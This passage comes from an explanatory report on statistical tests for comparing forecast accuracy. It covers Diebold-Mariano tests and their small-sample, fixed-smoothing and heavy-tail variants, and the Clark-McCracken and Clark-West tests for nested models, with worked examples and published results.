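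Sitaula and Opitz trained 720 networks, 30 for each of 24 designs, and no design beat the naive forecast on average. They argue that earlier studies reported errors 30 to 40 percent below the naive forecast's partly because those studies smoothed the test data, left out the naive forecast or reported only their best run.

They then took the best LSTM design and the best RNN design, averaged the forecasts of ten networks for each, and ran DM tests on the last 966 trading days. The differential is the network's squared error minus the naive forecast's, so a positive value means the naive forecast had the smaller error. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the reported means and statistics.

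| | Root mean squared error | Mean differential | DM statistic | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 53.16 | | | | |
| LSTM | 53.90 | 79.5 | 1.35 | 0.178 | −36 to 195 |
| RNN | 53.71 | 58.5 | 1.15 | 0.250 | −41 to 158 |

Neither result is significant. Sitaula and Opitz conclude that their test lacks the power to show a difference, not that the networks match the naive forecast.

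The intervals support this and are more informative than the p-values. The naive forecast's mean squared error is about 2,826, so the LSTM's true squared error could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 percent lower to 6.9 percent higher than that. For the RNN, the range is 1.5 percent lower to 5.6 percent higher. The networks may or may not be worse than the naive forecast, but a large improvement is unlikely. If Sitaula and Opitz had set an equivalence margin of 2 percent in advance, both comparisons would have been inconclusive.

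Sitaula and Opitz chose the two network designs by their errors on the same test days. This favored the networks, but they still had larger errors than the naive forecast. The errors are measured in index points and tend to grow as the index rises, so the differentials may not be stationary.

If the differentials kept the same average and variability, the LSTM's statistic would reach 1.96 after about 2,000 test days (roughly eight years of trading) and the RNN's after about 2,800 (roughly eleven years).

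## How far can the test be trusted in short or strongly correlated samples?

The standard DM test becomes unreliable when the test period is short and the forecasts are made several steps ahead. In one simulation with 75 forecasts made twelve steps ahead, it rejected a true null 16 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Newer versions bring that rate back to about 5 percent, but with so few forecasts they rarely detect a real difference in accuracy. If the loss differentials drift almost like a random walk, the newer versions are unreliable too.

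Most of the problem comes from the denominator of the statistic. The mean differential is easy to calculate, but its standard error depends on the long-run variance, which the researcher must estimate from the same few differentials.

### What overlapping forecasts cost

Some of the same surprises affect the errors of overlapping $h$-step forecasts, so even good forecasts have errors that are correlated up to $h-1$ periods apart.

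Suppose two equally accurate forecasters make errors that are each the sum of $h$ independent, normally distributed shocks of equal size, one per period. Errors $j$ periods apart share $h-j$ of their $h$ shocks, so their correlation is $(h-j)/h$. The correlation between the squared-error differentials is the square of this. For forecasts four quarters ahead, differentials one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06, so the long-run variance is 2.75 times the ordinary variance. The 37 four-quarter-ahead forecasts in the earlier inflation example would be equivalent to about 14 independent ones. With monthly data and forecasts twelve months ahead, 75 forecasts would be equivalent to about ten.

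Real differentials are often correlated for longer than $h-1$ periods. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, compared the Philadelphia panel's forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate with the naive forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. Forecasts of the current quarter do not overlap, so the original DM test uses only the ordinary variance and gives a statistic of 2.83. However, the differentials had a first-lag autocorrelation of 0.67, mainly because the naive forecast repeats last quarter's rate, so it is too low every quarter when unemployment rises for a year. With an estimator that also uses later lags, the statistic is 1.81, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level.

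### A correction for small samples

The original variance estimate is too small on average, even if the differentials are uncorrelated. The researcher measures each differential from the sample mean, which is closer to the data than the true mean is. These deviations add up to zero, so the sample autocovariances are slightly negative on average, and every extra lag pulls the estimate down further. For uncorrelated differentials, the estimate averages this fraction of the true variance:

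$$\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}$$

*Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1997) proposes multiplying the DM statistic by the square root of this fraction and replacing the normal threshold of 1.96 with one from the t distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom, which is larger in small samples.

For the ten differentials at $h = 1$, the fraction is 0.9. The statistic falls from 1.67 to 1.58, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.26. The correction is larger at longer horizons. With 40 forecasts made twelve steps ahead, the fraction is 0.51, so a statistic of 2.8 falls to 2.0, just below the threshold of 2.02.

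Researchers still use the correction in larger samples. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning forecasts of inflation with a traditional benchmark, applies it to samples of 204 to 208 forecasts. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the correction lowers a test statistic based on 204 forecasts by only about 0.2 percent.

The correction does not help if the differentials are correlated beyond lag $h-1$, because it keeps the original estimator's choice of lags. It also cannot fix a negative variance estimate.

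### When the variance comes out negative

If the ten differentials, in their original order, are for two-step forecasts, their lag-1 autocovariance of −2.3 makes the original variance estimate negative (−1.0), so the test statistic cannot be calculated.

One estimator that cannot be negative uses triangular weights, known as the Bartlett kernel. It multiplies the autocovariance at lag $j$ by $1 - j/M$, where the researcher chooses $M$. With $M = 2$, the weight at lag 1 is one half, and the estimate is 3.6 − 2 × 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.3. The standard error is then 0.36 and the statistic is 2.77.

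The result is hard to believe because the autocovariance of −2.3 is probably noise. Overlap should make neighbouring differentials similar, which would make their autocovariance positive. The test statistic is 1.67 without the autocovariance and 2.77 with it, so the researcher would declare a significant difference only because of an estimate with the wrong sign.

Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates of the long-run variance to be rare, but the early simulations only covered forecasts up to two steps ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated longer horizons. The table shows how often the estimate was negative when the forecast errors were uncorrelated and the null was true.

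| | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps ahead | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 4 steps ahead | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 steps ahead | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Strong correlation between the errors makes negative variance estimates less common. With 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, their share falls from 21.7 to 12.1 percent. In a simulation matched to a published study of euro-area inflation, about 15 percent of the estimates were negative with 25 forecasts made eight quarters ahead, and about a third were with 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead.

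When the variance estimate is negative, the researcher must choose how to proceed, and that choice affects the size of the test. The next table compares procedures for 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, with an intended size of 10 percent. Every procedure uses the 1997 correction when the estimate is positive. The last column shows each procedure's result for the ten differentials.

| If the estimate is negative | Size, uncorrelated errors | Size, strongly correlated errors | Ten differentials |
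|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as zero, so reject | 34.0% | 27.7% | Reject |
| Do not reject | 12.3% | 15.6% | Do not reject |
| Use the ordinary variance | 14.5% | 20.8% | Do not reject (1.58) |
| Use triangular weights | 19.6% | 21.8% | Reject (2.77) |

Diebold and Mariano suggested the procedure in the top row, reasoning that a negative estimate indicates a very small variance. This procedure has by far the worst size when errors are uncorrelated.

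### More lags and wider thresholds

A better approach is to use more of the autocovariances and admit that the resulting variance estimate is noisy. Econometricians call this **fixed-smoothing** inference.

Including more lags captures more of the correlation, but each extra lag adds noise. The usual theory ignores this noise because it assumes that $M$ becomes a negligible fraction of $P$ as the sample grows. In a test with 40 forecasts and $M = 9$, that fraction is 22.5 percent. In 2005, Kiefer and Vogelsang worked out how the statistic behaves if the fraction $b = M/P$ stays constant. The variance estimate then never settles on the true value, and the statistic is more spread out than a normal variable. For triangular weights, the threshold for a 5 percent test is approximately

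$$1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b^2 - 0.5324b^3$$

The threshold is 2.08 with 128 forecasts and $M = 5$, an example from Coroneo and Iacone, and 2.64 with 40 forecasts and $M = 9$.

Coroneo and Iacone also adapted a test that breaks the differentials down into cycles of different lengths and estimates the long-run variance from the $m$ longest. With 40 quarters and $m = 3$, these last 40, 20 and about 13 quarters. Each cycle gives two numbers, so the threshold is 2.45, from a t distribution with $2m = 6$ degrees of freedom. A similar test uses slow cosine waves, which each give one number.

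The simplest alternative cuts the test period into blocks, averages the differentials in each block and runs an ordinary t-test on the averages. The reordered differentials from earlier, in which wins came in runs, are 3, 4, 3, 1, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Cutting them into five pairs gives block averages of 3.5, 2, −1.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Their mean is 1 and its standard error is 0.89, so the statistic is 1.12, below the threshold of 2.78 for five averages.

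Harvey and colleagues found that the slow-cycle test was the best choice for forecasts more than one step ahead. With 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, its size was 9.2 percent for uncorrelated errors and 11.8 percent for strongly correlated ones, against the intended 10 percent. After adjusting all the tests to the same size, they found that it detected a real difference 63 percent of the time with uncorrelated errors, compared with 44 percent for the rule of not rejecting when the estimated variance is negative. For forecasts one step ahead, the 1997 correction detected a real difference 82 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the slow-cycle test.

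Ten forecasts are still too few. If the ten differentials, in their original order, come from two-step forecasts, the slow-cycle test with $m = 2$ gives a statistic of 9.0, because a series that alternates so sharply has almost no slow cycles.

### Forty quarters of GDP forecasts

*ForeComp* applies seven tests to one set of differentials, which compare the Philadelphia panel's forecasts of current-quarter output growth from 2007 to 2016 with the naive forecast. The thresholds in the table follow from each test's formula.

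| Test | Statistic | 5% threshold | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Triangular weights, $M = 4$, normal threshold | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Triangular weights, $M = 9$, wider threshold | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Slow cosine waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Slow cycles | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

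The three standard tests reject, but the four alternatives do not. The two tests with triangular weights have almost the same statistic, so they give different results only because their thresholds differ. With the wider thresholds, the test rejects only if $M$ is 1, 2 or 3, so a researcher could try several values and pick whichever result she preferred.

*ForeComp* takes the disagreement as a sign that the standard tests reject too often, and recommends trusting the alternatives. That advice is sensible, but the panel's lead was not necessarily luck. Coroneo and Iacone ran the same comparison over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, and both of their fixed-smoothing tests easily rejected equal accuracy, with statistics of 4.47 and 5.21. The panel's lead may have shrunk after 2007, or 40 quarters that include a financial crisis may be too few to detect it.

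Standard tests can exaggerate the significance of other leads in the same way. Coroneo and Iacone compared the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters with the naive forecast over 44 quarters. For GDP growth a year ahead, the original test gave a statistic of 2.09, which is significant at the 5 percent level. The versions using triangular weights and slow cycles gave 1.84 and 1.54, and neither was significant at the 10 percent level.

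### Size and power in simulations

*ForeComp* also reports simulations of the earlier comparison between model A, which always forecasts zero, and model B, which forecasts the average of recent observations. To measure size, the simulations set the true constant so that the two models are equally accurate. To measure power, they give model B only 25 observations to average, when it would need at least 75 to match model A. The table shows the results for 75 forecasts and an intended size of 5 percent. The power figures use thresholds adjusted to give every test a true size of 5 percent.

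| Test | Size, 1 step | Size, 12 steps | Power, 1 step | Power, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 4.7% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| With the 1997 correction | 4.2% | 10.8% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Triangular weights, $M = 4$, normal threshold | 5.9% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Triangular weights, $M = 12$, normal threshold | 9.9% | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| Triangular weights, $M = 12$, wider threshold | 4.4% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
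| Slow cosine waves | 5.2% | 4.5% | 12.1% | 6.2% |
| Five blocks | 5.5% | 4.5% | 12.4% | 6.6% |

The two rows with $M = 12$ use the same statistic, so the wider threshold alone cuts the size from 11.8 to 5.2 percent twelve steps ahead. Adding lags without widening the threshold makes the test worse one step ahead.

No test has much power here. At twelve steps, a test that rejected at random 5 percent of the time would do almost as well. With 1,000 forecasts, power at one step rises to 75 percent for the original test and about 81 percent for the test with triangular weights and a large $M$, but only 57 percent for the five-block test. In a second simulated design, the five-block test also rejected true nulls 9.6 percent of the time with 1,000 one-step forecasts, so the alternatives to the original test are not always accurate either.

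### Differentials that drift

Fixed-smoothing tests work when the correlation dies out well within the test period. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) studied what happens when it does not.

The simulated outcome depends on a constant and a predictor $x$. One forecast uses only the predictor, and the other uses only the constant. The predictor follows $x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, so when $\phi$ is close to 1 it drifts slowly and the constant-only forecast makes long runs of similar errors. The table shows how often a test with triangular weights and the wider thresholds rejected equal accuracy at the 5 percent level. Rejections are mistakes in the "equal" columns and correct in the "unequal" columns.

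| $\phi$ | 50 forecasts, equal | 50 forecasts, unequal | 100 forecasts, equal | 100 forecasts, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 48.2% | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 15.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.95 | 38.0% | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| 0.99 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

Power falls as the dependence rises. At $\phi = 0.85$, the test rejects more often when the forecasts are equally accurate than when they are not. Above 0.85 the rejection rate rises again, but the extra rejections are spurious. At 0.99 the test rejects a true null about two thirds of the time. The simulation slightly overstates the effect of dependence on power because the differentials also become more variable as $\phi$ rises. Their variance is about eight times higher at 0.85 than at zero, while the gap in accuracy stays the same.

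The spurious rejections occur because a drifting series can stay on one side of zero for a long time. A short test period may fall entirely within one such stretch, so that one forecast leads throughout and the differentials vary little around their average. Coroneo and Iacone proved that if the differentials are close enough to a random walk, the statistic has the same distribution in large samples whether the null is true or false. Using fewer slow cycles reduces the spurious rejections but does not eliminate them. Even with only the slowest cycle, the test rejected 42 percent of true nulls at $\phi = 0.99$ with 50 forecasts.

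Drift is most likely when a researcher compares a good forecast with a poor one, because poor forecasts tend to make the same mistake for many periods in a row. This can make it harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a close competitor.

Coroneo and Iacone illustrate this with euro-area inflation from 2010 to 2020. They compared an autoregression with a forecast equal to the average of the last ten years. One quarter ahead, the autoregression's mean squared error was 0.135 and the average's was 0.970, about seven times as large. The differentials had a first-lag autocorrelation of 0.85. If that correlation faded at a constant rate, the 44 quarters would be equivalent to about four independent observations. The slow-cycle test with $m = 3$ gave a statistic of 2.09, below its 5 percent threshold of 2.45. With $m = 6$ the statistic was 2.75, which is significant,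 but they discarded this result because $m = 6$ is the kind of setting that produces spurious rejections.

They recommend testing the differentials for a unit root, the property that makes a random walk drift, before running a DM test. In this example the test could not rule one out. Such tests have little power in short samples, so this result is a warning, not proof of a unit root. The simpler checks that Diebold recommends would give a similar warning. Some newer sequential tests need no assumption about dependence, but they require losses with a known upper limit, which squared errors do not have.

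### Rare, very large losses

A few extreme losses can also distort the test's results, even with thousands of forecasts. The normal approximation requires the loss differentials to have a finite variance, which may not be true for some financial series.

The **tail index** of a variable describes how quickly extreme values become rarer, and a variable with an index below 2 has infinite variance. Squaring an error halves its index, so forecast errors with an index of 3 have finite variance but their squares, with an index of 1.5, do not. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, simulated such series and found that a DM test with an intended size of 5 percent can reject a true null as often as 70 percent of the time, and that larger samples did not fix the problem.

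They recommend **subsampling**, which means recalculating the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data and using the spread of the results to set the test's thresholds. They applied it to forecasts of the risk of large losses on emerging-market currencies. The standard DM test favoured one model, which lets volatility respond to recent shocks, over each of nine rivals. With subsampling, they could not reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts based on a rolling window of past data were just as good.

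The test can also be unreliable for forecasts of rare events. A 99 percent interval forecast gives a range that should contain the outcome 99 percent of the time, so a correct one misses only two or three times in 250 trading days on average. Its loss is the width of the range plus a penalty for each miss. If the test period has no misses, the narrower of two intervals has the lower loss every time, even if it is too narrow. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when the expected number of misses is small, every valid test has almost no power, so the extra rejections from a DM test are errors.

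## What changes when one model contains the other?

Two models are nested if the smaller one is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. For example, a model that forecasts inflation from its past average is nested in a regression that adds the unemployment rate. When models are nested, the usual Diebold-Mariano (DM) test is biased against the larger one because estimating coefficients that may be zero adds noise to its forecasts. Researchers correct for this by changing the test's thresholds or by subtracting the noise from the larger model's error.

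### Errors in the coefficients

The DM test takes the forecasts as given, but forecasts from a fitted model reflect the errors in its estimated coefficients. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, worked out how these errors change the standard error when a researcher wants to know how accurate the models would be with their true coefficients.

Suppose she averages some quantity $f$ over her $P$ forecasts, such as a loss differential or a single model's forecast error. In large samples the average is approximately normal, centred on the expected value of $f$ at the true coefficients. Its variance is $\Omega/P$, where

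$$\Omega = S_{ff} + \lambda_{fh}\left(FBS_{fh}' + S_{fh}B'F'\right) + \lambda_{hh}\,FBS_{hh}B'F'$$

The first term, $S_{ff}$, is the long-run variance of $f$ at the true coefficients, and the DM test uses only this term. The third term comes from errors in the estimated coefficients. $F$ is the change in the expected value of $f$ when the coefficients change slightly, and $BS_{hh}B'$ measures how imprecise the estimates are. (For least squares, $h$ is the model's error times its predictors, and $B$ converts that into errors in the coefficients.) The middle term allows for correlation between $f$ and the coefficient errors.

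The weights $\lambda_{fh}$ and $\lambda_{hh}$ depend on the type of training window and on the ratio $\pi = P/R$, as Clark and McCracken set out.

| Window | $\lambda_{fh}$ | $\lambda_{hh}$ | Values when $P = R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | $1-\ln(1+\pi)/\pi$ | $2[1-\ln(1+\pi)/\pi]$ | 0.307 and 0.614 |
| Rolling, $P \leq R$ | $\pi/2$ | $\pi-\pi^2/3$ | 0.500 and 0.667 |
| Rolling, $P > R$ | $1-1/(2\pi)$ | $1-1/(3\pi)$ | |
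| Fixed | 0 | $\pi$ | 0 and 1 |

A test for bias shows how much the extra terms can matter. Suppose the series is a constant plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The researcher forecasts it with the average of her training window, and tests whether her forecast errors average zero. Here $f$ is the forecast error, so $S_{ff}$, $S_{fh}$ and $S_{hh}$ all equal $\sigma^2$, and $B = 1$. $F = -1$, because raising the forecast by one lowers the error by one. The formula reduces to

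$$\Omega = \sigma^2\left(1 - 2\lambda_{fh} + \lambda_{hh}\right)$$

With $P = R$, $\Omega$ is $2\sigma^2$ for a fixed window, because one unlucky training average shifts every forecast in the same direction. A test with an intended size of 5 percent that ignored the extra terms would reject unbiased forecasts about 17 percent of the time. For a rolling window, $\Omega$ is $0.67\sigma^2$, because an unusually high outcome makes one error positive but raises the next few forecasts, which pushes the later errors down. The same test would reject less than 2 percent of the time. With an expanding window, the two extra terms cancel exactly, and the simple standard error is correct.

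That cancellation is one of three cases in which a forecaster can ignore estimation error. She can also ignore it when the test period $P$ is short relative to the training window $R$. With an expanding window and $P$ a tenth of $R$, the weights on the estimation-error terms are only 0.05 and 0.09.

The third case matters most in practice. If she fits two non-nested regressions by least squares and compares their squared errors, $F$ is zero. Least squares estimates the coefficients that minimize expected squared error, and at a minimum a small change in the coefficients has almost no effect on that error. The ordinary DM standard error is then valid for comparing the models as well as the forecasts. If she fits by least squares and scores with some other loss, $F$ need not be zero.

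Clark and McCracken (2010) explain in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* that when data are revised, this result holds only if the revisions are "news", meaning that nobody could have predicted them from the first figures. If the first figures contain measurement error that the statistical agency later removes, estimation error contributes to the variance again.

### Why nested models break the theory

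West's formula needs $\Omega$ to be above zero. For nested models under the null hypothesis, it is exactly zero.

Models A and B from earlier in this report are nested. A always forecasts zero, and B forecasts a constant that it estimates by averaging past observations. If the true constant is zero, B with its true coefficient also forecasts zero. The two models then make the same error in every period, so the loss differential is always zero and has no variance. The t-statistic at the true coefficients would be zero divided by zero.

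The differentials in a real test are not zero, because B's estimated average $m_t$ is never exactly zero. For an outcome $y_{t+1}$, the differential is

$$y_{t+1}^2 - (y_{t+1} - m_t)^2 = 2y_{t+1}m_t - m_t^2$$

The first term averages zero, since $m_t$ depends only on earlier noise. The second is never positive, and its average size is $\sigma^2/t$, the variance of a mean of $t$ observations. With an expanding window, B's expected total loss over the test period is therefore

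$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{R+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{T-1}\right) \approx \sigma^2 \ln\frac{T}{R}$$

If the researcher trains on the first half of the data, this is about $0.69\sigma^2$, whether she has 120 observations or 12,000. The random part of the total also stays the same size. In an ordinary comparison, it would grow with the square root of the number of forecasts, and the central limit theorem would make it normal. Here the total converges to a non-normal distribution with a mean below zero.

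### Four statistics and their thresholds

Clark and McCracken developed tests for this situation. Write $\hat{u}_1$ and $\hat{u}_2$ for the forecast errors of the smaller and the larger model, $\hat{d} = \hat{u}_1^2 - \hat{u}_2^2$ for the difference in squared error, and $\hat{c} = \hat{u}_1(\hat{u}_1 - \hat{u}_2)$. With bars for averages over the test period and $\hat{S}$ for long-run variances, the four statistics are

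$$\text{MSE-}t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{S}_{dd}/P}}, \qquad \text{MSE-}F = \frac{P\,\bar{d}}{\text{MSE}_2}$$

$$\text{ENC-}t = \frac{\bar{c}}{\sqrt{\hat{S}_{cc}/P}}, \qquad \text{ENC-}F = \frac{P\,\bar{c}}{\text{MSE}_2}$$

MSE-$t$ is the DM statistic with a different critical value. The two $F$ versions divide by the larger model's mean squared error, so they don't require an estimate of the long-run variance.

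"ENC" stands for **encompassing**. One forecast encompasses another if mixing in some of the second does not improve the first. To test this, the researcher can regress $\hat{u}_1$ on $\hat{u}_1 - \hat{u}_2$. The slope is the best weight on the larger model's forecast in a mixture of the two. It is zero if the extra predictors are useless and positive if they help.

All four tests are one-sided because, with the true coefficients, extra predictors either lower the expected squared error or leave it unchanged. Only large positive values of the test statistics are therefore evidence against the null.

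Clark and McCracken expressed the large-sample distributions as integrals of a random path, and they found the thresholds by simulation. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, later found a much simpler form. They did so by proving that the test is equivalent in large samples to comparing conventional tests on the full sample and on the training window. For one extra predictor, an expanding window, one-step-ahead forecasts and errors of constant variance, MSE-$F$ has the same distribution in large samples as

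$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2\right) + \log\rho$$

Here $\rho = R/T$ is the share of the data in the first training window, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Their squares are both chi-squared with one degree of freedom, so the difference between them averages zero. The natural logarithm of $\rho$ is the larger model's expected loss from the calculation above, which is −0.69 when $\rho$ is one half.

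The table follows from this formula. It shows how MSE-$F$ behaves when the extra predictor is useless.

| Training share, $\rho$ | Average MSE-$F$ | Larger model has the lower error | 10% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.29 | 28% of the time | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 21% | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| 25% | −1.39 | 14% | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 8% | −0.34 | 0.72 |

In the last row the 10 percent threshold is negative, so a larger model can forecast slightly worse than the smaller one over the test period and still provide significant evidence that its extra predictor belongs in the model. This is possible because adding a useless predictor would usually have made the forecasts even worse.

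Each additional predictor adds another random term and another $\log\rho$. With two useless predictors and an even split, the average MSE-$F$ is −1.39, and the larger model has the lower error about 19 percent of the time.

### The fixed-regressor bootstrap

The simple formula and the published tables do not cover every case. If the forecasts are for several steps ahead, or the variance of the errors changes over time, the distribution generally depends on features of the data, except for the two $t$ statistics when there is a single extra predictor. Clark and McCracken proposed a **bootstrap**, which finds the threshold by rerunning the whole test on many artificial series in which the null hypothesis is true.

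Suppose the researcher has 120 quarters of inflation data. Her smaller model is a constant and her larger model adds last quarter's unemployment rate.

1. She fits both models to all 120 quarters. She keeps the fitted values of the smaller model and the residuals of the larger one.
2. She multiplies each residual by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution.
3. She adds the results to the smaller model's fitted values. This gives an artificial inflation series on which unemployment has no effect.
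4. She runs the complete walk-forward evaluation on the artificial series, using the real unemployment figures, and calculates the test statistic.
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, say 999.
6. She rejects the null at the 5 percent level if the statistic from the real data is higher than 95 percent of the artificial ones.

The name comes from step 4, which keeps the predictors (or regressors) at their actual values. Step 2 leaves large residuals at the dates when they occurred, so a volatile decade stays volatile in every artificial series. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, overlap makes the residuals correlated, so she also models that correlation and reproduces it in each artificial series.

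Clark and McCracken proved that the method is valid in large samples, and in their simulations it kept the test's size close to the intended level even at long horizons. Tests using thresholds from the large-sample distribution worked well one step ahead but rejected too often at longer horizons.

With 60 forecast origins, 999 artificial series require about 120,000 regressions. That is quick for least squares but impractical for a large neural network, which the theory does not cover. The theory also assumes that the data are not revised. Clark and McCracken found that if revisions remove measurement error, the usual test statistics for nested models grow without limit as the sample grows, even when the null is true. They proposed a modified statistic for that case.

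### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, offer a simpler method that needs no simulation. Let $g$ be the smaller model's forecast minus the larger model's. The larger model's error is then $\hat{u}_1 + g$, and squaring it gives

$$\hat{u}_1^2 - \hat{u}_2^2 = -2\hat{u}_1 g - g^2$$

If the extra predictors are useless, nothing in the larger model helps to predict $\hat{u}_1$, and the first term should average about zero. The second term is the noise from estimating useless coefficients. Clark and West add it back:

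$$\hat{f} = \hat{u}_1^2 - \left[\hat{u}_2^2 - g^2\right]$$

Suppose the smaller model has a mean squared error of 10.0 and the larger one 10.2, and the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.6. The raw difference is 10.0 − 10.2 = −0.2, which favours the smaller model. The adjusted difference is 10.0 − (10.2 − 0.6) = +0.4, which favours the larger one.

The researcher divides the average of $\hat{f}$ by its standard error, as in the DM test, and rejects the null if this statistic is above 1.645 for a 5 percent test or 1.282 for a 10 percent test. In this example $\hat{f}$ equals $-2\hat{u}_1 g$, so its standard deviation is roughly $2 \times \sqrt{10.0} \times \sqrt{0.6} = 4.9$. With 60 forecasts the statistic is only 0.63. She would need about 400 forecasts for an adjusted difference of 0.4 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

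Even if she had them, the result would not mean that the larger model forecast better, because its squared error was 2 percent higher. A positive adjusted difference means that the outcome tended to be above the smaller model's forecast when the larger model forecast more, and below it when the larger model forecast less.

The larger model's forecasts differed from the smaller model's in the right direction, but by too much. A mixture with a weight of $w$ on the larger model has a mean squared error of $10.0 - 0.4w + 0.6w^2$. This is lowest at $w = 1/3$, where it is 9.93, below the error of either model. She could not have known the best weight in advance. The adjusted difference is positive whenever some mixture beats the smaller model, but the larger model itself beats the smaller one only if the best weight is above one half.

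A significant result is therefore evidence that the extra coefficients are not all zero, and that the larger model would forecast better if it had enough data to estimate them precisely. Whether it forecasts better with the data available is a separate hypothesis about finite-sample accuracy. A result that is not significant can still be a reason to choose the smaller model. In *Clark-McCracken test*, Clark told a user on a software forum that if the smaller model is the true one, it should forecast better in practice and people should use it.

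### How well the adjustment works

The adjusted statistic is not exactly normal either. Clark and West checked 400 thresholds that Clark and McCracken had simulated, for up to 20 extra predictors and test periods up to 20 times as long as the training window. In nearly every case, a test with a threshold of 1.282 had a true size between 5 and 10 percent, and a test with a threshold of 1.645 had a true size between 1 and 5 percent. They stress that they have no formal proof.

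Their simulations of one-step-ahead forecasts agree. The table shows results for tests with an intended size of 10 percent.

| | Median size over 48 simulations | Power, stock-return example |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted test, normal threshold | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Clark-West test, normal threshold | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| Clark-West statistic, bootstrap threshold | 9.6% | 27.0% |

The last column comes from a simulation of monthly stock returns in which the predictor lowers the expected squared error by about 5 percent. Even with 360 forecasts, the best of the three methods usually fails to detect this improvement. The unadjusted test almost always fails, so a researcher who used it would very likely conclude that the predictor was worthless.

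Thresholds from the normal distribution are less reliable at long horizons. With 120 months to train on, a 120-month test period and forecasts twelve months ahead, the Clark-West test rejected a true null 18 to 19 percent of the time instead of the intended 10 percent. Bootstrap thresholds reduced this to about 11 percent.

Clark and West also applied the test to real data. For the monthly return on US stocks above the interest rate, the smaller model is a constant and the larger one adds the dividend-price ratio. For quarterly GDP growth, the smaller model uses last quarter's growth and the larger one adds an index of economic activity from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

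| | Smaller model's MSE | Larger model's MSE | Adjusted t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, rolling window | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.04 |
| Stock returns, expanding window | 18.91 | 19.14 | 1.17 |
| GDP growth, rolling window | 3.89 | 3.93 | 2.07 |
| GDP growth, expanding window | 3.80 | 3.67 | 2.07 |

The third row shows the pattern of the worked example in real data. The activity index made the forecasts slightly worse, but the adjustment of about 1.0 is 25 times the gap between the two errors, and the test rejects the smaller model. By the same arithmetic as before, a forecast about halfway between the two would have had an error of about 3.65. The index evidently contained information about growth, but the larger model had four extra coefficients, one for each of the last four quarters of the index, and 67 quarters were too few to estimate them well.

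For stock returns with a rolling window, the adjustment of about 0.67 only just offsets the larger model's deficit, so there is no evidence that dividends improve the forecasts. With an expanding window, there is weak evidence that dividends help, because the statistic of 1.17 is below the normal 10 percent critical value of 1.282 but above the exact one in Clark and McCracken's tables.

### Can anyone predict the stock market?

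The best-known dispute over nested comparisons is over the **equity premium**, the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. From 1872 to 2005 it averaged 4.85 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 17.79 percent. By the early 2000s many economists believed they could predict part of it from dividends, earnings, interest rates and similar variables. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) tested the main candidates with the same methods on the same data.

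Their benchmark was the average premium up to the forecast date. For example, a regression of the premium on last year's dividend-price ratio contains that benchmark, because it reduces to the average if the slope is zero. They measured out-of-sample accuracy as one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the benchmark's, adjusted for the number of coefficients. A negative value means the average did better. The table shows results for annual forecasts starting 20 years after each data series begins.

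| Predictor | In-sample $R^2$ | Out-of-sample $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.49% | −2.06% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.08% | −1.78% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20% | −1.72% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.63% | −1.77% |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.15% | −5.07% |
| Shares as a proportion of all new securities | 9.15% | 2.04% |
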